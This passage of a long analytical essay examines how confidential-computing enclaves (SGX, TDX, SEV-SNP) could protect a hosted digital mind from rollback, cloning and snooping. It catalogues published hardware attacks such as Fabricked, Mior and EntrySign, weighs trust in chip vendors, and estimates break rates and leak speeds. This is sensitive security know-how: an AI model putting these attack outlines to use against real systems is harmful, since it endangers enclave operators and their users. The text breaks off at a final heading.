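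In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026), 14 of the 72 SGX applications studied could be cloned in a way that caused real harm, including three that used counters. SGX stops a host from copying a running enclave and ties stored data to one chip. But a host can start any number of enclaves with the same program on that chip, and they can all open the same data. Intel acknowledges that nothing distinguishes these enclaves from one another.

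TDX has no built-in way to tie stored data to a chip. A mind hosted in TDX would probably get its disk key from an outside verifier each time it started, so the verifier could limit the number of copies. Fernandez and Brito (2023) built a system that does something similar with leases, which are permissions to run that expire after a set time. If the host reported a crash, the verifier could wait for the old lease to expire before issuing another. For the lease to expire on time, the enclave would need a clock the host couldn't slow down.

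Enclaves can also detect copies of themselves. With Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster, every copy of a program keeps using the same small part of the cache. If two copies run on the same machine, they push each other's data out, and each can detect this. The method was almost perfectly accurate in the best tests and slowed programs by at most 4%. It can't detect a copy on another machine, and a host can trigger false alarms by disturbing the cache.

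### Sharing the count among several machines

If one machine's counter is slow or under the host's control, several machines can keep the count together. In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), enclaves on different machines store one another's counters, so an attacker would have to reset all of them to restore an old value. Nimble keeps a record that can only grow, and several enclaves confirm its latest entry. Each request for that entry carries a nonce, as in attestation, so the host can't reuse an old reply.

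*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes a design for the system that protects Signal users' PINs. It divides each secret among SGX enclaves at Microsoft, SEV-SNP enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon, so an attacker would have to defeat all three. The group of enclaves at each company also withstands physical rollback of up to two of its machines.

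| Source | What it provides | Delay | Main weakness for a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matetic and colleagues | Shared counters | 1–2 ms on a fast local network | Needs a trusted start |
| Angel and colleagues | Shared record of the latest state | About 3–30 ms | Excludes physical attacks |
| Sommer and colleagues | Protected storage with an outside counter | 1–281 ms between updates, adjustable | A crash can undo everything since the last update |
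| Connell and colleagues | Limit on PIN guesses | 365 ms per recovery | Built for rare events, not constant use |

The figure for ROTE comes from the paper that presented it (Matetic, 2017). ROTE needs a trusted start because a host that cloned the whole group of enclaves during setup would have two groups, each keeping its own count.

A delay of 3 milliseconds per input wouldn't disturb a conversation at human speed, but it would seem like three seconds to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain. The mind could still think and move around its home while it waited, because only input from outside would need a number.

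Physical access is a greater concern than delay. A company that hosts both the mind and the counting machines could try to roll back the count with an interposer like DDRop's, which makes a processor read old data from memory. The machines should therefore belong to different owners, as in Signal's design.

A strict count would also block rewinding that the mind wants, such as recovery from a damaged memory. Burke and colleagues designed a system called Rebound for businesses that need to undo a faulty software update. It can restore an earlier version if a stated policy permits it, and it records who asked and why in a log that nobody can secretly edit. A mind could write such a policy in advance, perhaps requiring two friends to agree. Rebound can also permanently bar old versions from being restored, so a mind could rule out a return to a period it did not want to relive.

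### If the device's key leaks

A host that extracted the signing key from Christiano's device could sign any input with any number. It could then rewind the mind, run a thousand copies and question each one differently. The obfuscation would still hide the mind's thoughts, since it doesn't depend on that key, but the host could keep questioning copies until one revealed them. If the mind ran in an enclave, the host could also average its side-channel measurements over as many runs as it wanted.

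Researchers have extracted signing keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP machines, so an enclave on the host's own server would be a poor choice for the counting device. A sealed device from another maker would be better, and the mind could require signatures from several such devices. If each device had its own key, a leak would expose only the minds that relied on that device. A leak of the manufacturer's key would be worse, because an attacker could create fake devices that looked genuine.

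Moving to a new device after a leak would protect the mind only from then on, because snapshots the host had saved earlier would still accept the old key. Christiano suggested that the quantum version could regularly destroy its secret and create a new one, which would make old snapshots useless. An ordinary device could do the same with its signing key, if it erased the old one and nobody had extracted it first.

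### Whether the mind would notice

A rewound mind has only the memories in its saved state, so it would not notice a gap. It also could not tell a forged signature from a real one. Any evidence of tampering would have to come from outside the mind.

A mind's friends could help detect rewinding. If each kept a note of their latest exchange with the mind, they could tell it had been rewound when it forgot a conversation. The 2017 work on collective memory describes a similar protocol, in which an enclave's users work together to detect rollbacks and diverging copies, provided that they trust one another. It handled between 96 and 2,063 times as many operations per second as a simulated SGX counter. But it can only detect a copy that talks to the users. A host that wanted to interrogate a mind in secret would keep that copy away from its friends, who would go on talking to the original and notice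 nothing.

A check at every start would be harder to avoid. The mind's software could refuse to run until an outside guardian approved the restart, and the guardian could record each request. The host would then have to claim a crash to justify each one. One crash in a month is unremarkable, but 21 requests in an afternoon would give the guardian good reason to refuse the next one and move the mind elsewhere.

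## Deciding how far to trust the chip vendor

Every protection described so far, including the guardian who approves a restart, relies on a processor that works as its vendor claims. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* says that in theory an enclave's users have to trust only the processor's maker. But that company has at least eight separate duties, and a failure at any of them could expose a mind.

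| The vendor must | Who could detect a failure, and how |
|---|---|
| Design the chip so that its isolation works | Outside researchers, by attacking chips they have bought |
| Have the chip made as designed | The vendor or a specialist laboratory, by taking a chip apart and comparing it with the design files |
| Write sound firmware and microcode | Researchers, by reading the source code if it is public and by reverse engineering if it isn't |
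| Guard its signing keys | The vendor, from its own records; others only if a forgery turns up |
| Guard the chip secrets it keeps and destroy the rest | The vendor's staff, or an auditor they let in |
| Repair flaws promptly | Anyone, by comparing the dates of reports and updates |
| Disclose flaws | Whoever reported the flaw; probably nobody if the vendor found it first |
| Refuse or resist orders to help a government | The vendor and the government, unless a court case or a leak makes the order public |

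Outsiders can check the technical duties fairly well, and their findings at AMD and Intel are a reasonable guide to how often vendors make mistakes.

### Three attacks on AMD's start-up

The table in which AMD's processors record the owner of each page of memory is called the Reverse Map Table. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, explain that it needs a 16-byte entry for every 4,096-byte page. For a server with 4 terabytes of memory, that comes to

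$$\frac{2^{42}}{2^{12}} \times 16 = 2^{34}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 16 gigabytes, which is far too much to store on the chip. AMD therefore keeps the table in ordinary memory, where some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table itself. This works once the table is complete. While the machine is starting, however, the table is still empty, and something else has to keep the hypervisor out until the AMD Secure Processor has written the first entries.

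AMD's Secure Processor puts up two temporary barriers to protect the Reverse Map Table while setting it up. Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could still write to the table, and that one false entry was enough to defeat SEV-SNP. They turned on a virtual machine's debug mode, faked its attestation, inserted their own code, and restored old register contents. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

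The next attack, Fabricked, used the interconnect, the circuitry that carries data between the cores, the Secure Processor and memory. The BIOS sets some of the interconnect's routes when the machine starts, then asks the Secure Processor to lock them. AMD doesn't trust the BIOS, because the host or the motherboard's maker can change it. But Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) discovered in *FABRICKED* that the Secure Processor never checked that the lock was on. They altered the BIOS so that it skipped the request, then diverted the Secure Processor's writes away from memory. The Secure Processor reported a successful start, and the table kept whatever the hypervisor had already put there.

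The attackers then turned on debug mode by the same trial and error as in DDRop. With an even chance of success each time, they should need an average of

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{n}{2^n} = 2$$

attempts. Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 on average over 1,006 trials, and a trial took about 1.6 milliseconds. The victim could not detect the failed attempts. Forging a virtual machine's attestation worked every time.

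*Mior* (2026), from XCA, a project that collects attacks on AMD's interconnect, describes another way to divert the writes. According to The Hacker News, the researchers believe the Secure Processor reads values back to check that they arrived. So they redirected its writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the correct values. The machine started without errors, but the Secure Processor had left part of the real table unfilled, including the entry that protects the table itself. The researchers could then turn on a virtual machine's debug mode and read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding turned on.

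Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A host has all of these, and a server that runs AI models probably already has a graphics card. The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, but think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected.

Two other attacks exploited the Secure Processor's own memory accesses. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made it write values chosen by the attacker, and XCA's *Staleus* made it use out-of-date data from memory. AMD fixed the flaws one by one, but the fixes didn't end this type of attack. Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked and also works on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, so a host could probably have used it all along.

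These cases also bear on the duty to disclose. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for Fabricked on server chips dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025, but AMD did not publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues had shown how to use it to read a virtual machine's memory. That score would mislead someone choosing a machine to host a mind. For Mior, AMD planned to send server makers the repaired platform firmware in December 2026, the month after the attack became public.

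### A signature check with a published key

Microcode determines how the processor carries out its instructions, so anyone who can replace it can change what the chip does. AMD signs its microcode updates to prevent this. A digital signature normally covers a short hash of the data and is safe only if nobody can make different data with the same hash.

Early in 2025, researchers at Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. AMD had hashed the updates with CMAC, a message authentication code, which was the wrong kind of function because it is secure only while its key is secret (Openwall, 2025). AMD had built the same key into its processors so that they could check updates, and TechSpot reports that the key came from an example in a US standards document. With that key, the researchers could write their own microcode and make the processor accept it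 as AMD's.

Google's advisory on the oss-sec mailing list describes a demonstration in which malicious microcode made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. If a mind's software relied only on that instruction for randomness when generating encryption keys, the host could work out the keys. Other malicious microcode could presumably spy on the enclave directly.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD introduced Zen in 2017, so anyone who had recognised the key could have exploited the flaw for about eight years. AMD has issued a microcode fix, and a virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active.

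AMD and Google had meant to keep the flaw secret until customers had the fix, but in January 2025 an update page from the computer maker Asus mentioned it first (TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*). A host that saw the page would have learned that there was a flaw to look for.

### Google's two reviews of Intel TDX

Google wanted more assurance about TDX before using it in customer products, so it assembled a team to review it. Intel gave the reviewers source code, documents and regular meetings with its engineers. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen et al., 2023) reports that the team considered 81 possible lines of attack over nine months and confirmed ten security flaws. The most serious was in an Intel-signed module that starts TDX. The module mishandled interrupts as it returned from its privileged mode, which could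 have let a host run its own code in that mode and break into any TDX virtual machine on the server. Intel fixed the flaws before the product's release.

Aktas and colleagues also criticised the design because Intel signs several modules of this kind for different purposes, and they all run with the same privileges. A mistake in a module unrelated to enclaves could therefore compromise TDX.

The second review covered a later version of TDX that added 34,862 lines of code and can move a running virtual machine to another server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that gave the hypervisor complete control over a virtual machine and four that leaked confidential memory from the TDX module. Unlike the 2023 flaws, these were in software that customers were already using. Intel had fixed all five by the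 time the report came out, and Google saw no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

Migration matters for a mind because the virtual machine takes no part in the move and is not notified of it. The TDX module must ensure that only one instance runs at a time. A flaw in that code might let a host duplicate the mind while pretending to move it, though Swidowski and colleagues don't report such an attack.

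Both teams had to leave gaps in their reviews. The first had no microcode source, no details of the hardware's construction and no test machine, and acknowledged that parts of its review were "based on trust". The second had a test machine but excluded attacks that reveal a virtual machine's memory access patterns, so its findings are not evidence of protection against attacks like TDXRay, which reconstructed users' prompts from those patterns.

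Neither team could see the source code of MCHECK, which verifies that the BIOS has configured the machine safely before TDX starts. Intel ships MCHECK encrypted in its microcode updates. Aktas and colleagues warn that a flaw there could compromise the whole start-up sequence. AMD's Secure Processor makes similar checks, which Fabricked bypassed.

Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's interconnect too, but gave up because its checks were proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD, which had published much of the relevant firmware. AMD's worse record with start-up attacks may therefore partly reflect its chips being easier to study. XCA gives one reason Intel may be safer. TDX doesn't rely on a separate security processor, so Staleus doesn't apply to it. But I wouldn't choose Intel to host a mind just because nobody has published a version of Fabricked for it.

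Google's position is also awkward for a mind. It sells TDX machines to its customers, so it has the skill and the motive to look for flaws, but if it also hosted the mind, it would know about those flaws before the mind's friends did. Schlüter and colleagues see the same problem with disclosure in general, because cloud companies must hear about a flaw early enough to install the fix, even though they may be the attackers.

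### What a stolen or compelled key would permit

EntrySign gives some idea of what someone could do with AMD's signing keys. A vendor has several kinds of signing key, and the damage depends on which one leaks.

| What the attacker has | What it permits | What it doesn't permit alone |
|---|---|---|
| The key that certifies chips | Vouching for a chip that doesn't exist, then forging reports from it | Reading an enclave that is already running |
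| The key that signs firmware or microcode | Making genuine chips run altered code | Reaching a machine without access to it |
| The secret of one chip | Signing reports as that chip, even if the verifier accepts only listed machines | Forging reports from other chips |

A court order could have much the same effect as a theft. The vendor might be able to comply without handing over a key, by signing a single altered update and giving it to the host. Aktas and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the TDX module can read a virtual machine's memory directly. An altered module could therefore copy a mind with the host's help.

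Checking version numbers would not catch this, because the vendor could give altered firmware the current number. A TDX report also includes a hash of the TDX module, which a verifier can compare with the hash of the module Intel has published. That would expose an altered module, but the comparison relies on microcode that the vendor could also alter. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes a stronger arrangement at Apple, which records every production build for its private AI servers in a public log. Its customers' devices connect only to servers whose software is in the log. If chip vendors logged their microcode in the same way, and chips ran only logged microcode, an update made for one machine would be much harder to hide.

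### What Intel and AMD keep

Intel's published design for SGX gives each chip two root secrets. Intel generates one, the provisioning secret, and keeps a copy so that it can later recognise the chip and certify its attestation keys. The other protects data that enclaves store on disk. Intel says it does not keep this second secret after manufacture, but no outsider can confirm this. If it is true, Intel couldn't decrypt the stored data even under a court order.

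This benefits a mind in TDX less than it seems, because TDX has no built-in equivalent of SGX's sealed storage. TDX attestation relies on SGX, so the copy Intel keeps still matters.

AMD's arrangement is less clear from outside, but AMD presumably keeps a secret from which it can calculate its chips' attestation keys. A Zen 3 or Zen 4 server chip has a different key for each combination of four version numbers, each of which can run from 0 to 255, so there are $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, possible keys per chip. AMD issues certificates for these keys on request, including for firmware that didn't exist when it sold the chip, and it can hardly have stored them all in advance. The secret would also let AMD, or anyone who obtained it, sign as the chip. AMD offers cloud companies other keys without a chip identifier, and its specification states that AMD maintains the seed for those.

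SEV-SNP can also give a virtual machine a storage key derived from the chip's attestation key. If the inference is right, AMD could recalculate that key too, though it would also need the inputs the virtual machine supplied. A mind would do better to get its disk key from a verifier that AMD doesn't control.

Attackers can also obtain secrets when the vendor has made no record-keeping mistakes. According to Unmitigated Risk, on 31 March 2026 the researcher Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, an Intel chip family for inexpensive computers, after getting the chip to run his own microcode. The key is fixed in the hardware, so Intel can't replace it with an update. Shen and Qin's extraction of the root secret from an AMD server chip had a similar result.

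### Hidden changes in manufacture

A dishonest employee or a government could also alter the chip itself. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden back door in a mass-produced server processor, but researchers have shown that such a change could be very hard to detect. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a random number generator modelled on Intel's by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The output would have passed the usual tests, and the wiring would have looked normal under a microscope.

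Detection has improved since then. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope, compared the pictures with the design files, and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences. The three they missed were all on the most advanced of the four, a type far older than the chips in current servers. The method also needs the confidential design files, and it destroys the chip, so an inspector can test other chips from the same batch but never the one that will run the mind. Sampling would be almost useless against a single altered processor sent to a particular host.

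AMD designs its server processors but depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Intel makes most of its server chips in its own factories, which leaves fewer companies to trust but also fewer people outside Intel who might notice something wrong.

### Governments as owners and as courts

Intel and AMD are American, so US law probably matters most. Two cases show what a court order to a chip vendor might look like, though neither involved one. In 2013 a court ordered the email company Lavabit to surrender the private key that protected its users' connections. Its owner eventually handed over the key and shut the service down. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write and sign special software for a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. No appeal court decided whether the law allows such an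 order.

Other countries have more explicit powers. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act and Australia's Assistance and Access Act let officials order companies to give technical help, usually in secret. It is much less certain that either country could enforce an order to alter an American company's chips.

The US government also became a part-owner of Intel under an agreement, announced in August 2025, to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The agreement gave the government no board seat or special right to information, and committed it to vote with the board on most matters. Taiwan's government has long owned about 6% of TSMC. Neither stake gives a government formal control over signing keys or production lines.

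The ownership probably matters less than the law, which applies equally to AMD and Intel. But it could affect how hard a company fights government demands. Apple was free to fight the FBI publicly, whereas a company that depends on the government for money and contracts might prefer a quiet agreement. That is a guess about motives, and no public evidence shows that Intel or AMD has signed altered code or given up a key for any government. But a company under a secrecy order couldn't reveal that it had done so, so a clean public record is weaker evidence here than it is for technical flaws.

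In one well-documented case, a security vendor betrayed its customers. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades sold weakened machines to governments around the world. The full story became public only in 2020, and a digital mind might need its privacy for longer than those 50 years.

People with no interest in digital minds already worry about whose law applies. SC Media describes enclaves as a key technology in Europe's plans for sovereign cloud services, meaning ones that foreign powers can't control. A European company that ran those services on Intel or AMD chips would still depend on firmware signed in the United States.

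### Can outsiders keep a vendor honest?

The vendors can point to a good deal of openness. Intel has published the TDX module's source code and paid attention to what Google found in it. Microsoft has done its own joint review. AMD's decision to publish its firmware made Fabricked possible, and AMD fixed the flaw once it knew. AMD sometimes goes further than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides fixes for a flaw that takes physical access to exploit, although AMD had declined to provide them for another physical attack.

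Vendors also have a lot of business to lose. A survey cited by Unmitigated Risk found in December 2025 that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. A vendor caught signing a back door for one customer's machine would give its other customers good reason to leave. Bug bounties also lead more researchers to look for flaws by paying those who report them.

Bounties only work if researchers trust the company to pay. TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* (June 2026) reported that AMD took 124 days to patch a flaw and then refused the reward. The flaw was in an update program for home computers, so it isn't direct evidence about enclaves. But a researcher who has found a flaw in SEV-SNP might hesitate to report it to AMD after reading the article.

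The critics mainly complain that the people who depend on these chips can't inspect them. The parts still closed include Intel's MCHECK, both companies' microcode and the physical designs. *SKYFALL* had to attack an AMD processor to read its microcode patches in decrypted form. Vendors have ordinary reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and making attackers work harder. EntrySign suggests that secrecy doesn't reliably stop attackers, since outsiders found the key anyway. But because of the secrecy, no independent reviewer could have pointed out the error in 2017, when AMD could have corrected it easily.

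Unmitigated Risk criticises companies more broadly for taking SGX, which Intel designed to protect films and similar content on desktop computers, and using it in shared data centres, where the threats are different. It still supports the technology and praises Signal's use of it. For a mind, I think the critics have the better argument about reputation, which discourages only the failures that somebody is likely to notice. Researchers have found many accidental flaws, so vendors have good reason to avoid those. But an altered update, signed under a secrecy order and loaded onto one machine, might never be discovered.

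### The least trust any enclave requires

A careful guardian can reduce how much a mind has to trust the chip vendor. If the vendor is slow to repair a flaw, the guardian can refuse to use the affected machines once the flaw is known. Published source code lets outsiders check some of the firmware. If the disk key comes from an independent verifier, it matters less whether the vendor destroyed its copies of the chip's storage secrets.

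Even then, the mind must trust that its own processor matches the design, and that neither the design nor the unpublished code has a flaw known to the host but not to the guardian. It must also trust everyone who can use the vendor's signing keys, or who holds copies of the vendor's chip secrets, never to use them on the host's behalf. Attestation can't remove the need for this trust, because the verifier relies on the same keys to decide whether a report is genuine.

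A mind has to trust the chip vendor for as long as it stays on that vendor's chips. During that time the vendor may come under new managers, new owners or a new government, and any of them could use the keys that the mind accepted when it moved onto the chips.

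## Estimating how long a mind's secrets would hold

A mind's guardian who accepts the vendor still needs to know roughly how often enclaves fail and how much information leaks when they do. The published record isn't enough to predict when a mind's secrets would leak, but it can show which assumptions affect the estimate most.

### What counts as a break

In the table below, a break is a published attack, demonstrated on real SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP hardware, that let a host obtain an enclave's data or keys, control what ran inside it, or forge its attestation. Attacks that only infer data from a program's timing or memory accesses don't count, because a different program might not leak.

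This rule is lenient, since it leaves out TDXRay, which reconstructed people's prompts. The vendors' own rules are even more lenient. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for finding side channels in SEV-SNP machines, classes every technique in the toolkit as known and out of scope, though AMD's Zen 5 chips have features that address two of the leaks. AMD and Intel wouldn't count the interposer attacks either.

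The SGX fix dates up to 2023 come from van Schaik and colleagues. Each is the date the vendor released the fix, and a host may have installed it much later.

| Product (attack, year public) | Access needed | What leaked | Fixable by update? | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX (Foreshadow, 2018) | Host's software | Memory, registers, attestation keys | Yes, with hyperthreading off | Q2 2018 |
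| SGX (buffer attacks, 2019) | Host's software | Data moving inside the processor | Yes, with hyperthreading off | Q1–Q3 2019 |
| SGX (Plundervolt, 2019) | Host's software | Encryption keys | Yes | Q4 2019 |
| SGX (CacheOut and SGAxe, 2020) | Host's software | Memory, registers, attestation keys | Yes | Q2 2020 |
| SGX (CrossTalk, 2020) | Software on another core | Storage and signing keys | Yes | Q2 2020 |
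| SGX (VoltPillager, 2021) | Equipment controlling the voltage | Encryption keys | No | None |
| SGX (ÆPIC Leak, 2022) | Host's software | Part of memory, registers | Yes | Q4 2022 |
| SGX (Downfall, 2023) | Host's software | Vector registers | Yes, except on Skylake | Q3 2023 |
| SEV-SNP (CacheWarp, 2023) | Hypervisor | Control, by undoing writes | Yes | 2023 |
| SEV-SNP (BadRAM, 2024) | One visit to a memory module | Forged attestation | Yes | By 2025 |
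| SEV-SNP (EntrySign, 2025) | Host's software | Control of microcode | Yes | By February 2025 |
| SEV-SNP (RMPocalypse, 2025) | Hypervisor | Memory, forged attestation | Yes | 2025 |
| SGX, SEV-SNP (Battering RAM, 2025) | Interposer | SGX memory, forged SEV-SNP attestation | No | None |
| SGX (WireTap, 2025) | Interposer | Attestation key | No | None |
| SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP (TEE.fail, 2025) | Interposer | Attestation and signing keys | No | None |
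| SEV-SNP (StackWarp, 2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Keys and passwords | Yes | July 2025 |
| TDX (migration flaw, 2026) | Hypervisor | All memory | Yes | September–December 2025 |
| SGX on Gemini Lake (2026) | Attacker's own microcode | Root key | No | None |
| SEV-SNP (Fabricked, 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Memory, forged attestation | Yes | November–December 2025 |
| SEV-SNP (BREAKFAST, 2026) | Host's software | Control of protected records | Yes | By May 2026 |
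| SEV-SNP (Staleus, 2026) | Hypervisor | Memory | Yes | By 2026 |
| SEV-SNP on Milan (Shen and Qin, 2026) | Host's software | Root secret, forged attestation | AMD plans no fix | None |
| SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP (DDRop, 2026) | Interposer | TDX memory, forged TDX attestation | No, but a TDX setting blocks part of it | None |
| SEV-SNP (SKYFALL, 2026) | Hypervisor | Registers, disk key | Yes | Microcode August 2026 |
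| SEV-SNP (Mior, 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Memory, forged attestation | Yes | Firmware August 2026 |

The table starts in 2018 because earlier attacks exploited leaks or bugs in particular programs and didn't break SGX itself, according to defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023). Updates could fix 18 of the 25 breaks. Of the other seven, five need special equipment and two recovered secrets built into the chip.

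Fifteen of the breaks became public in 2025 or 2026. Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich found five of them, so the increase partly reflects how many people are looking and doesn't necessarily mean that enclaves are getting worse.

StackWarp lets a hypervisor shift the pointer that a program uses to find its temporary data. AMD rated it low severity, according to a report reposted on the OpenText Cybersecurity Community, although its discoverers at CISPA, a German research centre, said it could expose keys and passwords. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) advises operators to consider turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines that especially need protection against tampering.

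### The chance of a break

Breaks that need no tampering with the memory or its connection have been more frequent for SEV-SNP than for TDX. SEV-SNP has had ten since its first chips appeared in 2021, or about 1.75 a year, while TDX has had only one since early 2023. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed more TDX flaws that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The table omits them because the bulletin describes no demonstrated attack. Counting them as one more break would give TDX two in just under four years, or about 0.5 a year.

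As an illustration, suppose serious breaks arrive independently at an average rate of $r$ per year. The chance of at least one in $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-rT}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $T = 10$, this is $1 - e^{-5}$, or 99.3%. The chance in a single year is 39%.

The security consultancy defuse.ca would wait until attestation-breaking bugs fell to about one every three years before placing much trust in any enclave. At that rate, a mind would still have a 96% chance of being exposed to at least one such bug within ten years. To keep the chance below 10% over 50 years, such bugs would have to occur less than once every 475 years or so.

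The formula is only a rough guide, because breaks come in clusters. Four of the breaks in the table became public within about a month in autumn 2025. If breaks cluster but keep the same average rate, long periods without one become more likely, so the true chance of a break is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

### The share of time exposed

A host can use most breaks only until someone installs the repair. If each break stays usable for $D$ years, a mind is exposed at any given moment if at least one break began during the previous $D$ years. The share of time exposed is therefore

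$$1 - e^{-rD}$$

The next table continues the illustration with $r = 0.5$.

| Time each break stays usable | Where the figure comes from | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days | Average time for half of motherboard products to get an SGX update | 7% |
| 6 months | Lower end of defuse.ca's planning range | 22% |
| 1 year | Upper end of the same range | 39% |
| 3 years | Assumes the attacker finds each flaw years before researchers do | 78% |

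The last row is speculative, but anyone who had noticed EntrySign early could have exploited it for about eight years. Disclosure embargoes also delay public knowledge of a flaw. Giersfeld and colleagues told AMD about BREAKFAST on 26 September 2025 and agreed not to publish until 12 May 2026, 228 days later.

Even when a vendor fixes a flaw before it becomes public, a verifier may not be able to insist on the fix. Intel released the fix for the TDX migration flaw between September and December 2025. According to Swidowski and colleagues, the process that lets verifiers check for it would start only after the flaw became public on 10 February 2026. The flaw affects only virtual machines that allow migration, and the attestation report shows that setting, so a careful guardian could still have avoided it. But a mind that refused migration would have to stop whenever the host serviced its machine.

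How much these percentages matter depends on the attacker. A burglar who gets into the data centre on one random day needs a usable break on that day, so the relevant figure is the share of time exposed. The host is there every day and can wait for the next break, so its chance of success is closer to 99.3%, unless the guardian moves the mind in time.

### How much a slow leak can carry

A break doesn't always let the host take everything at once. As a second illustration, suppose a language model writes 50 tokens a second from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Its output carries at most

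$$50 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 850 \text{ bits per second},$$

or about 106 bytes. A leak of one kilobyte a second could carry all the model's text nine times over.

Some real leaks are slower than that. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* covers two speculative-execution attacks reported in August 2026, neither on an enclave. In one, researchers ran two of their own programs on Cloudflare's servers and used the first to read a login token they had placed in the second at up to 12 bits a second. The other attack read an operating system's memory at 5.47 bytes a second.

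At 12 bits a second, an attacker would get only about a seventieth of the model's raw output. Text is predictable, so the attacker could guess some of the rest. A host could also run the model 70 times slower to capture all of its output, although anyone talking to it would notice.

Copying the model itself takes much longer. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so at one kilobyte a second the copy would need

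$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{11}}{10^3} = 1.4 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ years}.$$

An attacker extracting 5.47 bytes a second would need about 800 years to copy a digital mind of about 140 gigabytes. Copying an emulated brain with 1,700 terabytes of connections would take more than 50,000 years, even at about 1 kilobyte a second. The brain would also keep changing during that time, so the copy would combine parts recorded at different moments.

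A slow leak could therefore expose a mind's conversations long before it exposed enough to copy the mind. An attack that turns on debug mode is much faster, because the host can then read memory at close to normal speed. At a gigabyte a second, reading the 140 gigabytes would take 140 seconds.

### Why a leaked key removes the delay

The host usually stores the mind's encrypted files, so it may not need to copy the mind through the leak. Suppose the files are encrypted with a 256-bit (32-byte) key. A leak of one kilobyte a second would reveal the key in about 0.03 seconds, and a leak of 12 bits a second would take about 21 seconds. The host could then decrypt its own copy of the files at full speed.

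Errors wouldn't help much. The second August attack read memory with about 92% accuracy. If each byte has an independent 92% chance of being right, a single reading of the whole key is correct about 7% of the time:

$$0.92^{32} \approx 0.07$$

The host would need about 14 readings on average, which would take less than a minute and a half at 5.47 bytes a second. It could test each reading by trying to decrypt a file.

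Part of a key may also be enough. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* ranks keys as the most sensitive thing an enclave holds, partly for this reason. A host that knew 200 bits of a 256-bit key would have $2^{56}$ possibilities left, which it could try in about 20 hours at a trillion guesses a second.

### Opening old backups later

A host that can't break the enclave today can keep the mind's encrypted backups and wait until it can. The theft of SECRET's shared key showed the danger, because that key could decrypt records from before the attack. A backup made in 2027 stays private only if nobody extracts its key while an enclave still holds it. At 0.5 breaks a year, the chance of at least one break while the key is in use is 99.3% if the key is used for ten years, and 39% if the mind's software erases it after one.

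Changing keys every year protects a messaging service better than it protects a mind, because a mind's current state contains most of its older memories, while this year's messages needn't contain last year's. One stolen key could therefore expose nearly everything the mind remembered while that key was in use.

Software can't erase the keys that SGX derives from secrets built into the chip, and a chip with new microcode can still derive the keys for older versions. Unmitigated Risk reports that the key taken from Gemini Lake compromises the whole hierarchy of keys derived from that generation's built-in secrets. Someone with the chip and a file that an enclave encrypted years before the attack could presumably now read the file.

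### Evidence of real use

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a host using any attack in the table against a real customer. Intel said in 2020 that it knew of no successful use of this kind of processor flaw outside a laboratory. Google Cloud reported no evidence of exploitation in its February 2024, August 2024 and February 2025 bulletins on AMD flaws, the last of which covers EntrySign. Its 2026 bulletins on AMD and Intel flaws don't mention exploitation, but Swidowski and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the TDX flaws they discovered against Google's customers.

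The *Overview*, however, warns that automated tools for exploiting this type of processor flaw are already circulating, though it gives no example of a criminal using one on an enclave.

This is good evidence that such attacks aren't common among ordinary criminals, but much weaker evidence about hosts, because an attack that only reads memory may leave no trace and the host keeps the logs. When Google looks for misuse of a flaw that requires control of the hypervisor, the suspects are its own staff and anyone who has broken into its systems. A mind that feared its host would therefore be relying on that host to investigate itself.

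Suppose ten hosts had each stolen data this way, and each had a 5% chance of getting caught. The chance that the public would know of none of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

### The dispute over the record

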